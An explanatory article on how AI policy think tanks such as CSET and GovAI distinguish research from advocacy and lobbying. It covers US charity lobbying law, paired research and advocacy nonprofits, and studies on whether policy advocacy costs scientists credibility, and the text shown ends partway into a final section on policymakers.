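# Separating advocacy from research in AI policy organizations

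## What the norm asks of AI policy research organizations

AI policy research organizations are think tanks and university centers that study how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence. Their staff publish reports, brief officials, testify to legislatures and train people who later work in government. Many of these organizations follow a norm of informing decisions without campaigning for any particular one.

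Advocacy means any effort to get a particular policy adopted or rejected, whether it targets officials or the public. Lobbying is the part of advocacy that a law defines and limits. In US tax law it means attempts to influence legislation, and a charity may do only a limited amount of it. An organization can therefore advocate without lobbying, for instance by pressing an agency to change a rule.

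Two organizations come up throughout. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. It opened in 2019 and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), quickly grew into the largest AI policy research organization in the world. Its staff study subjects such as Chinese military purchasing, AI chips and biotechnology, mostly with US national security in mind.

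GovAI began at Yale University in 2016, moved to Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. On its About page, GovAI calls itself a think tank and says it aims to help governments and companies make good decisions as AI grows more capable. It has offices in London and Washington. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

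### Three different commitments

When a think tank promises to stay out of politics, it may mean that it won't favor a party, won't take institutional positions, or won't lobby. People often confuse these promises, but an organization can keep any one of them without keeping the other two.

Favoring no party is the least demanding requirement. A nonpartisan organization backs no party or candidate, but it may argue for a bill as long as it would argue the same way whoever sponsored it. A typical trade association is nonpartisan in this sense, even though it takes official positions on the issues that affect its members and lobbies for those positions.

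An institutional position is a policy view that an organization holds as a whole, as opposed to the view of a named author. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, disclaims such positions in a standard notice. For example, its page for *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2025 *Science* article by Bommasani, Arora and 18 colleagues, includes the sentence "Carnegie does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". The notice also attributes the views to the authors and states that Carnegie, its staff and its trustees may not share them. This rule covers whose view a publication represents and leaves authors free to recommend policies as bluntly as they like. Two Carnegie scholars could therefore publish opposite recommendations without breaking it.

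A promise not to lobby restricts an organization's conduct but not its opinions. An organization could publish a firm official view on AI regulation on its homepage and still keep the promise if nobody on its staff tried to influence a vote.

### Where CSET draws the line

CSET states its version of the norm under the heading "Nonpartisan Approach" in its *Funding Policy*. It calls itself a nonpartisan research organization and writes, "We do not advocate for policies but rather provide data and analysis to policymakers." It also says its publications "may include researchers' assessment of actions that would promote security interests", which looks rather like advocacy. It adds that it does not lobby for specific actions but is proud to present its experts' findings.

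The heading is a little misleading, because an organization can be nonpartisan and still advocate for policies. Refusing to advocate is a separate and much stronger promise.

The third sentence is the most important. It attributes the assessments to researchers, which keeps them at some distance from CSET itself, and makes them conditional: if the goal is security, this action would serve it. An analyst may therefore argue, with evidence, that tighter controls on some chip would slow a rival's military. But CSET rules out adopting that recommendation as an organizational goal and pressing officials until they enact it. The same sentence can appear in a recommendation and in a campaign, but the two differ in what the people behind them do next and in whether new evidence could still lead them to drop it.

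This distinction is weak because "security interests" is itself a goal that somebody chose, and in Washington, calling an action good for security is close to recommending it. CSET also attributes assessments to its researchers, but its policy does not say, as Carnegie's does, that the organization itself holds no views.

GovAI appears to have published no comparable rule. Its About page describes research "to support informed decision-making" and frames its work on regulation as questions about the effects and trade-offs of different proposals, but does not rule out advocacy, lobbying or institutional positions. The closest thing to an independence rule is GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, an older page from when another charity, Effective Ventures, was its legal sponsor. Under that policy, people with conflicts of interest recuse themselves from decisions, and GovAI refuses donations that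 it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. The policy does not mention advocacy. GovAI may well have a stricter internal rule, but outsiders cannot hold it to an unpublished one.

GovAI's researchers do make policy recommendations. In 2025 they proposed that Britain set up a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development. For a new fellowship track in 2026, aimed at work other than traditional research, GovAI sought people with experience in fields including issue advocacy. None of this conflicts with anything GovAI has publicly promised. CSET, however, has written "We do not advocate", which critics can quote if they think it has done so.

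### One finding, six steps

A hypothetical case makes the boundaries easier to see. Suppose a law requires AI developers to report any model whose main training run uses more than a set amount of computation. A researcher at a think tank that has made all three commitments finds that several of the most capable models go unreported, because developers now do much of the work after the main run and so stay below the threshold. The table shows each step as her finding reaches people outside the think tank.

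| Step | What happens | Favors no party | No institutional position | No lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | She publishes the flaw under her own name and recommends counting all training computation | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Private briefing | She explains the flaw to legislative staff from both parties and compares possible fixes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Requested testimony | A committee invites her; speaking for herself, she explains which fix would work best | Kept | Kept | Kept |
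| Agency comment | The agency that runs the reporting scheme asks for comments; the think tank files one in its own name and asks for the fix | Kept | Broken | Kept, because no legislation is at issue |
| Endorsement of a bill | The think tank tells legislators that it supports a bill to rewrite the threshold | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Public campaign | The think tank buys advertisements asking people to call their senators about the bill | Kept | Broken | Broken |

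The think tank could take all six steps and remain nonpartisan. It would stop being nonpartisan if it urged people to vote against a senator at the next election, or if it briefed only the party it hoped would win. So an organization that describes itself only as nonpartisan has told the public very little about whether it campaigns for policies.

The briefing and the testimony are the two rows whose classification can change, because it depends more on what the researcher says than on where she says it. If she ends the briefing by asking staff to put her wording into a pending bill, she is lobbying.

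CSET's own practice has tested the limits set out in the testimony row. Its interim executive director, Helen Toner, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation chaired by Senator Chuck Grassley. Her written testimony, Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that existing whistleblower laws focus on outright illegal activity and leave AI employees largely unprotected. She wrote that Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act "would be a significant improvement on this status quo", which is an assessment of an action and so allowed by CSET's policy. But three pages later, her seventh recommendation, which opens with "Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act", calls for that action.

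The first page of the testimony gives Toner's CSET title, and the text includes no notice that the views are personal. Whether such a sentence legally counts as lobbying depends on an exception for advice that a committee requests, but it is hard to read as anything other than advocacy for a named bill by the head of an organization that says it does not advocate. CSET could fairly reply that committees want recommendations from their witnesses, and that a witness who described the gap in the law but avoided mentioning the chairman's bill would have been coy. That reply is a good defense of the testimony but a weaker defense of the funding policy's wording.

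Comments to agencies raise the question of whether the organization or its individual scholars should sign. When the White House asked in early 2025 for ideas for its AI Action Plan, CSET submitted "a set of strategic recommendations" and presented them as its own. Among other things, it asked for more federal research money, a dedicated task force in the intelligence community to monitor technology transfers to China, and whistleblower protections. CSET had therefore already endorsed the general idea behind Toner's seventh recommendation a year earlier; she added the name of a bill. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also answered the request, but *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp 2025) listed the individual authors whose input the response included. An organization with Carnegie's rule could submit the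 same text only under its scholars' names.

Filing a comment does not determine whether an organization is an advocacy group or a research body. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, answered the same White House request in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

A newspaper article can also be advocacy, even when it isn't part of a campaign. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, three CSET researchers, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan, argued against the ban in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. CSET promoted the article on its own site under its headline, *States are regulating AI when Congress won't. Don't take away their power* (2025), and its annual report later reprinted a passage warning that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot".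 The three researchers signed as individuals, so the article does not commit CSET to a position. But they were trying to get a pending measure rejected, which is advocacy by the ordinary definition.

Taken literally, then, CSET's promise is stricter than its practice. Most of the record fits a narrower version, in which CSET researchers publicly state their conclusions about policies, including those before Congress, but CSET does not organize efforts to get them passed. Even this version is hard to reconcile with Toner's call to pass a bill.

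### GovAI's policy work in 2025

GovAI described 2025 as its most active year so far for policy engagement, and very little of that engagement took the form of a paper followed by a briefing.

Much of this advice went to AI companies. The leading developers maintain safety frameworks, which set thresholds for unacceptable risk and policies for staying below them. GovAI researchers gave companies feedback on these documents and helped policymakers understand them. This work breaks none of the three commitments, because a company is not a legislature and private comments on a draft are not an institutional position. Any concern would be about independence, since an organization could honor all three commitments and still be too close to the firms it studies. GovAI researchers also worked out how third parties could check whether companies follow their frameworks, which makes that independence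 relevant.

GovAI also sent staff on part-time or full-time secondments to public bodies including Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. A secondee who drafts advice for a minister is doing the minister's work, so it would be odd to call this lobbying, but it may give a researcher more influence over a policy than any op-ed would. The norm mostly doesn't cover secondments, because it concerns pressure from outside.

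The hardest case is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting from people the Commission called "interested independent experts". One vice-chair was Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The title page of the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lists him as a working group vice-chair and gives no employer.

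A public authority had asked for the chapter, and drafting it breaks none of the three commitments. But on July 10, 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs also issued a statement telling the Commission what it needed to do next. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the statement with its copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 staff and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They also raised a problem with the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. They warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years, whereas they had drafted the chapter for some 5 to 15 companies at the frontier. They proposed several remedies, including updating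 the threshold.

This comes close to the invented example. In the same year, GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various computation thresholds through 2028. The chairs may or may not have had that forecast in mind, but a GovAI researcher belonged to the group that publicly urged officials to deal with the problem.

The statement favored no party. The group signed it as chairs and vice-chairs, so it was not GovAI's position. It mostly addressed how an executive body should apply a law already in force, which puts it largely outside the US tax definition of lobbying. It was still advocacy, and a CSET employee in Anderljung's place would have had to justify signing it. GovAI had made no public promise to avoid advocacy. Its annual report lists the vice-chair role under "Policy Engagement", so the organization takes some credit for the post while the opinions remain Anderljung's.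 Carnegie's disclaimer allows the same division.

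## How US nonprofit law divides research from lobbying

US law allows research charities to do some lobbying. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities and foundations that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Since 1934, Congress has required only that "no substantial part" of their activities be lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*. The law does ban them outright from supporting or opposing candidates. A think tank that promises never to lobby therefore goes further than the law requires, and CSET's promise not to advocate for policies is stricter still.

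### How much lobbying a charity may do

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has two ways to measure a charity's lobbying. The default is the "substantial part" test, under which the IRS weighs all the facts, including money spent and staff and volunteer hours. The test sets no percentage limit. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and also owe 5% of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe another 5%. Because the limit is unclear, charities have good reason to lobby much less than the law may allow.

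A charity can instead file a short form to elect the section 501(h) test, which measures only spending. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that overspends in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it risks its exemption only if it lobbies excessively over four years. Churches and private foundations can't make this election.

The limit depends on the charity's spending on its exempt purposes. That includes administration and the lobbying itself but leaves out some fundraising costs. Take a hypothetical charity with $11.9 million of qualifying spending, a figure that matches GovAI's total spending in 2025. (GovAI's own position would depend on its legal form and on how much of its spending qualified.)

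| Qualifying spending | Share that may go to lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $10.4 million | 5% | $520,000 |
| Total: $11.9 million | | $745,000 |

The charity could spend all $745,000 on direct lobbying, which means approaching legislators and their staff. It could spend only a quarter of that, $186,250, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* (govinfo) taxes the amount over the overall limit or the amount over the grassroots limit, whichever is greater. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, including $250,000 on grassroots lobbying, it would owe about $16,000 for exceeding the grassroots limit, even though its total spending was far below the overall limit.

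The schedule lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity that spends $500,000 may use 20% of it for lobbying, while the hypothetical charity may use about 6%. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of qualifying spending, so one that spends $100 million may use only 1%. Still, $745,000 a year would pay for a small team of lobbyists, so a research organization of that size that employs none has chosen not to.

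### What counts as lobbying

The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* gives detailed definitions for charities that make the election. A direct lobbying communication goes to a legislator, a legislative employee or another official who helps shape legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it. Specific legislation includes a proposal that hasn't been introduced yet, if the charity supports or opposes it.

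To count as grassroots lobbying, a message must also encourage its audience to act. A charity does this when it tells readers to contact a legislator, prints a legislator's phone number, supplies a petition or names the legislators who are undecided on the bill. An article that praises a pending bill and recommends its enactment, but does none of these things, isn't grassroots lobbying. The article in which three CSET researchers opposed a ban on state AI regulation would therefore fall outside the definition unless it did one of them. The rule is stricter for paid advertising. If a charity runs an advertisement about a highly publicized bill within two weeks before a vote, the advertisement may be presumed to be lobbying even without a call to action.

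The widest exception is for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". To count as nonpartisan, the work must set out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, but it may still argue for a position. In a Treasury example, a study finds that a pesticide is extremely harmful, calls a pending Senate bill to ban it "an appropriate and much needed remedy" and names undecided senators on the committee. If the study also gives the case for the pesticide, the charity can publish it without using any of its lobbying allowance. If the study also told readers to write to those senators, it would count as lobbying.

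The charity must also distribute the work fairly, and can't send it only to people who already favor one side. One of Treasury's examples is two television programs, one for a pesticide law and one against it. The programs qualify if they air at comparable hours, but not if the one supporting the law airs on Thursday evening and the one opposing it airs early on Sunday morning.

This exception covers most of what AI policy researchers publish, including papers that recommend particular bills. The law therefore differs from the norm of separating advocacy from research. CSET's funding policy contrasts advocating for policies with providing data and analysis, but the tax rule treats a paper that does both as research if the analysis is fair.

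A separate exception covers technical advice that a legislative body requests in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a rule for foundations that Treasury also applies to charities, sets the conditions. The request must come in the name of the committee or other body, and the reply must be available to all its members. A phone call from a senator's office doesn't qualify, nor does a signed letter from a single senator. Opinions and recommendations ordinarily qualify only if the committee asked for them or they directly relate to the material it asked for.

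Helen Toner's call for the Senate Judiciary Committee to pass a whistleblower bill would fit this exception if the committee had invited her in writing and the bill was close enough to what the invitation covered. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American innovation, so whether the bill was close enough depends on the invitation's wording. Her testimony might also qualify as nonpartisan analysis, because she told a committee to pass a bill rather than telling readers to contact their legislators. Under either exception, the testimony would not count toward the lobbying limit. A charity that submits testimony against a bill without being asked is lobbying unless the testimony qualifies as nonpartisan analysis.

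### Why agency comments usually fall outside

The tax definition of legislation covers action on bills, resolutions and similar items. Treasury doesn't count executive, judicial or administrative bodies as legislative bodies. In its example, a state passes a law requiring licenses for day care providers, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules. Sending the proposal doesn't count as lobbying.

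An AI charity could likewise draft an agency's entire reporting scheme for large training runs without using any of its lobbying allowance. The agency might adopt the draft word for word, giving the charity more influence than most lobbyists have over a statute. Anyone who uses the tax definition of lobbying to decide whether an organization is trying to shape policy will miss this work.

Messages to executive officials usually don't count as lobbying, but a message does count if its principal purpose is to influence legislation. In an example from the eCFR, a charity can urge a park authority to buy a piece of land without lobbying, even if the authority will then need money from the legislature, but a charity that gives the authority a proposed budget to submit to the legislature is generally lobbying. CSET's 2025 request that the White House seek more federal research money, one of many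 recommendations, looks closer to the first case.

### Foundations and the people who write grants

Private foundations are 501(c)(3) organizations that typically get their money from one family or company and make grants to others. They face much stricter lobbying rules than public charities, which can spend a limited amount on lobbying tax-free. A foundation pays a 20% tax on all its lobbying spending, and a manager who knowingly agrees to the spending may owe 5%, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 4945 Taxes on taxable expenditures*. The IRS writes in *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* that the tax "is so significant that it generally acts as a lobbying prohibition". Foundations can still publish nonpartisan analysis and answer written requests for technical advice.

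Private foundations can also fund public charities that lobby. A grant for general support isn't taxed if the foundation doesn't earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. A grant for a specific project isn't taxed if it is no larger than the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation that gives $150,000 owes no tax, while one that gives the full $200,000 has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000.

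Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021) reports that many found grant letters forbid public charities to use the money to influence legislation, although federal tax law doesn't require such a clause. Alliance for Justice promotes advocacy by nonprofits, so it has an interest in this reading of the law, but the Treasury examples support it. A think tank may therefore refrain from lobbying on principle or because of the terms of its grants, and outsiders who haven't seen the grant letters can't easily tell which.

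Organizations that exist to lobby have a harder time using foundation money, because the general-support rule protects only grants to public charities. They depend more on individuals and on funders that the foundation rules don't cover. This is a disadvantage in AI policy, where the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed in 2025 after funding trouble.

### The ban on supporting candidates

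Elections are the one area where a 501(c)(3) has no allowance. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes the ban as absolute and as covering indirect participation. A charity may hold candidate forums or publish voter guides if it shows no bias. An AI think tank could therefore compare every candidate's position on AI regulation, but not in a way that favored one of them.

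The ban on campaign activity is often called the Johnson Amendment because Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it to a tax bill in 1954. The IRS has enforced it lightly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the agency investigated 205 organizations for alleged campaign activity between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, or about 26 a year.

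The ban was still law in 2026, though its application to churches was in dispute. Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS in 2024. After the change of administration, the government joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to bar enforcement against the two churches. The court dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, because federal law restricts lawsuits that interfere with tax collection. It didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

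The plaintiffs appealed. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), published by one of the plaintiffs, reports that the Justice Department asked the appeals court in September to reverse the dismissal. Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026) reports that the department largely agreed with the religious groups. The Treasury and the IRS also plan new guidance for houses of worship. None of these developments permits a secular think tank to endorse a candidate.

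Britain's rules are different. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for changes in law or policy if the campaign supports its charitable purposes. A charity may not have a political purpose, and political activity can't become its sole and continuing activity. It may back a policy that a party also supports, but it may not back the party or a candidate, and its trustees must protect its independence. The Commission's guidance sets no percentage or cash limit like the American schedule. It defines political activity more broadly than US tax law defines lobbying, because it includes attempts to change the policies and decisions of government bodies, such as pressing a ministry to alter a rule.

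### Paired organizations

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under I.R.C. Section 501(c)* (2024), social welfare nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and may also campaign in elections if that isn't their primary activity. Their donors, however, generally can't deduct their gifts. Some groups therefore run two legally separate organizations, a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

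The legal reasoning behind this division goes back to a 1983 Supreme Court case, *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. A nonprofit argued that the limit on charities' lobbying violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidize the group's lobbying through tax breaks and hadn't stopped it from speaking. Organizations put that distinction into practice by pairing a charity that receives deductible donations with a separate organization that lobbies.

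Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for specific bills. Its 501(c)(3) counterpart, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), works on policy research, education and what it calls issue promotion. CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes the two as separate legal entities that may share resources as the IRS permits and under a formal legal agreement. Each uses donations only for its own activities. Gifts to CRI may be tax-deductible, subject to IRS approval, but gifts to ARI are not.

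The resource-sharing agreement matters because paired organizations often want to share an office or an expert. If CRI paid the full salary of someone who spent half the week lobbying for ARI, tax-deductible gifts to CRI would fund ARI's lobbying. A proper agreement requires ARI to pay half the salary.

The statute also prevents a charity from raising its lobbying limits by splitting into several organizations. If any charity in an affiliated group has made the 501(h) election, the IRS applies the limits to the whole group as if it were one organization. Without this rule, the hypothetical $11.9 million charity could divide into ten equal parts and raise its combined allowance from $745,000 to $1.94 million. The rule applies only among 501(c)(3) organizations, so a 501(c)(4) partner's lobbying doesn't count against the charity's allowance.

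A charity's research can still count as lobbying after it is published. Suppose CRI published a paper endorsing a bill, and ARI then mailed it to thousands of people with a letter asking them to call their senators. Under the federal regulation on later use, the money CRI had spent on the paper in the six months before the mailing could count as grassroots lobbying if CRI had prepared the paper mainly for that purpose. CRI could protect itself by first distributing the paper widely without the letter. Use by a related organization is relevant evidence of the original purpose, but use by an unrelated one counts against the charity only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the two cooperated. The rule doesn't apply if ARI's lobbyists only give the paper to Senate offices, because that is direct lobbying.

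The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has a similar partner, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that calls itself a "nonpartisan advocacy organization". The Fund's priorities include American chip manufacturing and preventing malicious AI use. It also says it educates policymakers about AI safety, which a charity could also do. The two organizations differ more in their tax status and the Fund's freedom to lobby than in subject matter.

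### When the same people also work on elections

Public First Action uses the structure in electoral politics. It is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to three political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections. One PAC supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan. The group has raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

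Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertisements, must name their donors publicly, but a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic had barred the group from using its gift to influence federal elections, so Transformer concluded that the money came from other donors, whom the group hadn't named. The arrangement is common in Washington, as Transformer acknowledged, but it is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

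Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded both Public First Action, with Chris Stewart, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), with Eric Gastfriend in late 2023. As of March 2026, ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* listed him as president. On the same page, ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities. Refusing non-US money avoids some questions under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people doing political work for foreign principals to register. ARI also says it runs "fully independently" of its donors, but that can't be literally true, because its listed donors include Carson and Gastfriend.

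Pairing ARI with CRI protects what tax law is meant to protect. If the two keep proper accounts, ARI can lobby as much as it likes without endangering CRI's tax exemption or its donors' deductions. Foundations can support CRI's research without paying for ARI's campaigns. A group that wants to do both research and lobbying would be foolish to give up such substantial benefits.

Reputation is harder to divide. A legislator who resents the CAIS Action Fund's lobbying will see the same name on CAIS's research. Staff for a member of Congress might ignore a careful, lawfully funded CRI paper because a PAC linked to Carson had helped the member's opponent. Giving the research and advocacy organizations different leaders and clearly different names would reduce that risk but make coordination harder. In its public account of its arrangement with ARI, CRI says that their money and tasks are separate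 but does not commit to separate leadership.

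## Whether avoiding advocacy earns policymakers' trust

The main argument for staying out of advocacy is that officials believe research more readily when the researchers aren't campaigning for anything. Officials can't check most technical work themselves. A Senate aide who receives a paper on training computation can't rerun the numbers, so she judges the people who wrote it. If they are also campaigning for a bill, she may suspect that they left out whatever hurt its chances. She has less reason to suspect this of researchers who stay out of advocacy. They can also still get a meeting when the other party takes over the committee, because they have no record of fighting its members.

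Parts of this argument come from older debates about climate scientists. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 of them, notes that only a scientist's peers can assess whether the work is objective. Earl Holland, then a research communications official at Ohio State University, argued in *Communication Gap* that scientists are credible partly because people think they judge impartially from data, and that taking a side tests that impartiality.

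In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argues that a reputation for independent expertise survives elections better than a party alignment does. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, many AI policy groups recast their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht argues that political operatives see through this and start to treat a group they had regarded as a somewhat neutral expert as a political actor. Leicht considers a reputation for independent expertise worse than being a political insider but much better than being an outsider. The essay offers no measurements, and it criticizes partisan repositioning rather than policy advocacy. It calls the approach it prefers "expert advocacy".

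### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke made the best-known general version of the argument in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and lets others decide how to use them. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would do. In the earlier example of a reporting threshold that misses the most capable AI models, an honest broker would compare several ways to fix the threshold, and an issue advocate would press for one of them. By these definitions, Helen Toner's recommendation that Congress pass a specific whistleblower bill was issue advocacy, regardless of the quality of her analysis.

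In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke calls advocacy by individuals a legitimate choice with benefits and drawbacks, but argues that institutions lose far more by advocating because their authority depends on serving the whole public. The essay's main example comes from Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. In 2006, Pielke asked Press why the Academy had never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defense system, known as "Star Wars". Press replied that roughly 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so he thought politicians would dismiss any report from the Academy, even one by a balanced committee.

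This story supports a stricter rule than most AI policy organizations follow. Academy members signed the petition as individuals, so a rule against institutional positions, like the Carnegie Endowment's, would have allowed it. If Press was right, an organization can lose its standing when too many of its people say the same thing, even under their own names. But nobody knows whether Congress would have dismissed the Academy's report, because the Academy never wrote it.

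### Experiments on the public

Researchers have tested whether advocacy lowers credibility, mostly by showing Americans a scientist who does or doesn't take a stand. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 US adults to read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, which one of the researchers wrote for The Conversation, describes the experiment's six versions of the post, ranging from a recent finding about carbon dioxide levels to calls for specific measures, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly.

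The 2017 study counts against the view that advocacy as such destroys trust. But one Facebook post is very mild advocacy, and Eos noted that readers might react differently to an institution. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that scientists shouldn't take them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

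Members of the same group then tested whether the choice of policy matters more than the act of recommending one. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 US adults an op-ed by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. A second also proposed a mild law, such as signs about hand washing, and a third proposed a controversial one, such as compulsory annual flu shots. Readers rated Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8.

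Proposing the flu mandate lowered the researcher's rating by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). But the controversial proposal on severe weather raised his rating by 0.26, and those on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. The mild proposals raised it by almost 0.3 points for severe weather and climate change and had no significant effect for flu or marijuana. On this evidence, a researcher can often recommend a policy without lowering his rating. Calling for AI developers to be licensed may be closer to proposing the flu mandate than to proposing the hand-washing signs, but the experiment did not include AI as a topic.

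Scientists lose more credibility when their behavior is more confrontational. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), each participant compared two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first experiment, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with the two about equally.

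In the second experiment, with 636 Americans, the activist scientist had been arrested for blocking a railroad. Participants rated the credibility of that scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15 for a colleague who stuck to research and teaching, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. Trust in the whole research field also fell, by 0.25 standard deviations. Most AI policy advocacy is similar to the activism in the first experiment or milder, so the small effect found there is the relevant one. Even that effect may be a little larger than it would be in everyday conditions, because people who see two scientists side by side are likely to notice the contrast.

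The experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who openly acknowledge their values may lose credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values. An AI research group that says it was founded to prevent a catastrophe could therefore lose some readers' trust even if it recommends no policies.

### Endorsing a candidate is different

The largest effects come from elections. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 who supported Biden or Trump.

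Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article by 14 percentage points, from 37%. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

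Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a whole. A newer paper by Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), based on three experiments with 6,281 participants on journals' endorsements in 2020 and 2024, suggests wider harm. According to Pielke's summary, endorsements lowered trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives.

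These studies are good evidence against endorsing candidates, which US law already bars every 501(c)(3) from doing. They are much weaker evidence on whether a think tank should support a bill. Zhang makes the same distinction, contrasting the *Nature* result with Kotcher's finding that policy advocacy does little or no harm. People who cite the *Nature* study as a reason for AI researchers to avoid policy advocacy are relying on evidence about party politics. That evidence becomes more relevant when a bill becomes a party cause.

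In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of one. By analogy, CSET's written statement that it does not advocate may increase the trust it would lose if caught advocating, because more people would be surprised than if it had promised less.

### What policymakers do

The participants in these experiments were ordinary Americans. Legislative staff may react differently because they deal with lobbyists every day and may assume that a source wants something.

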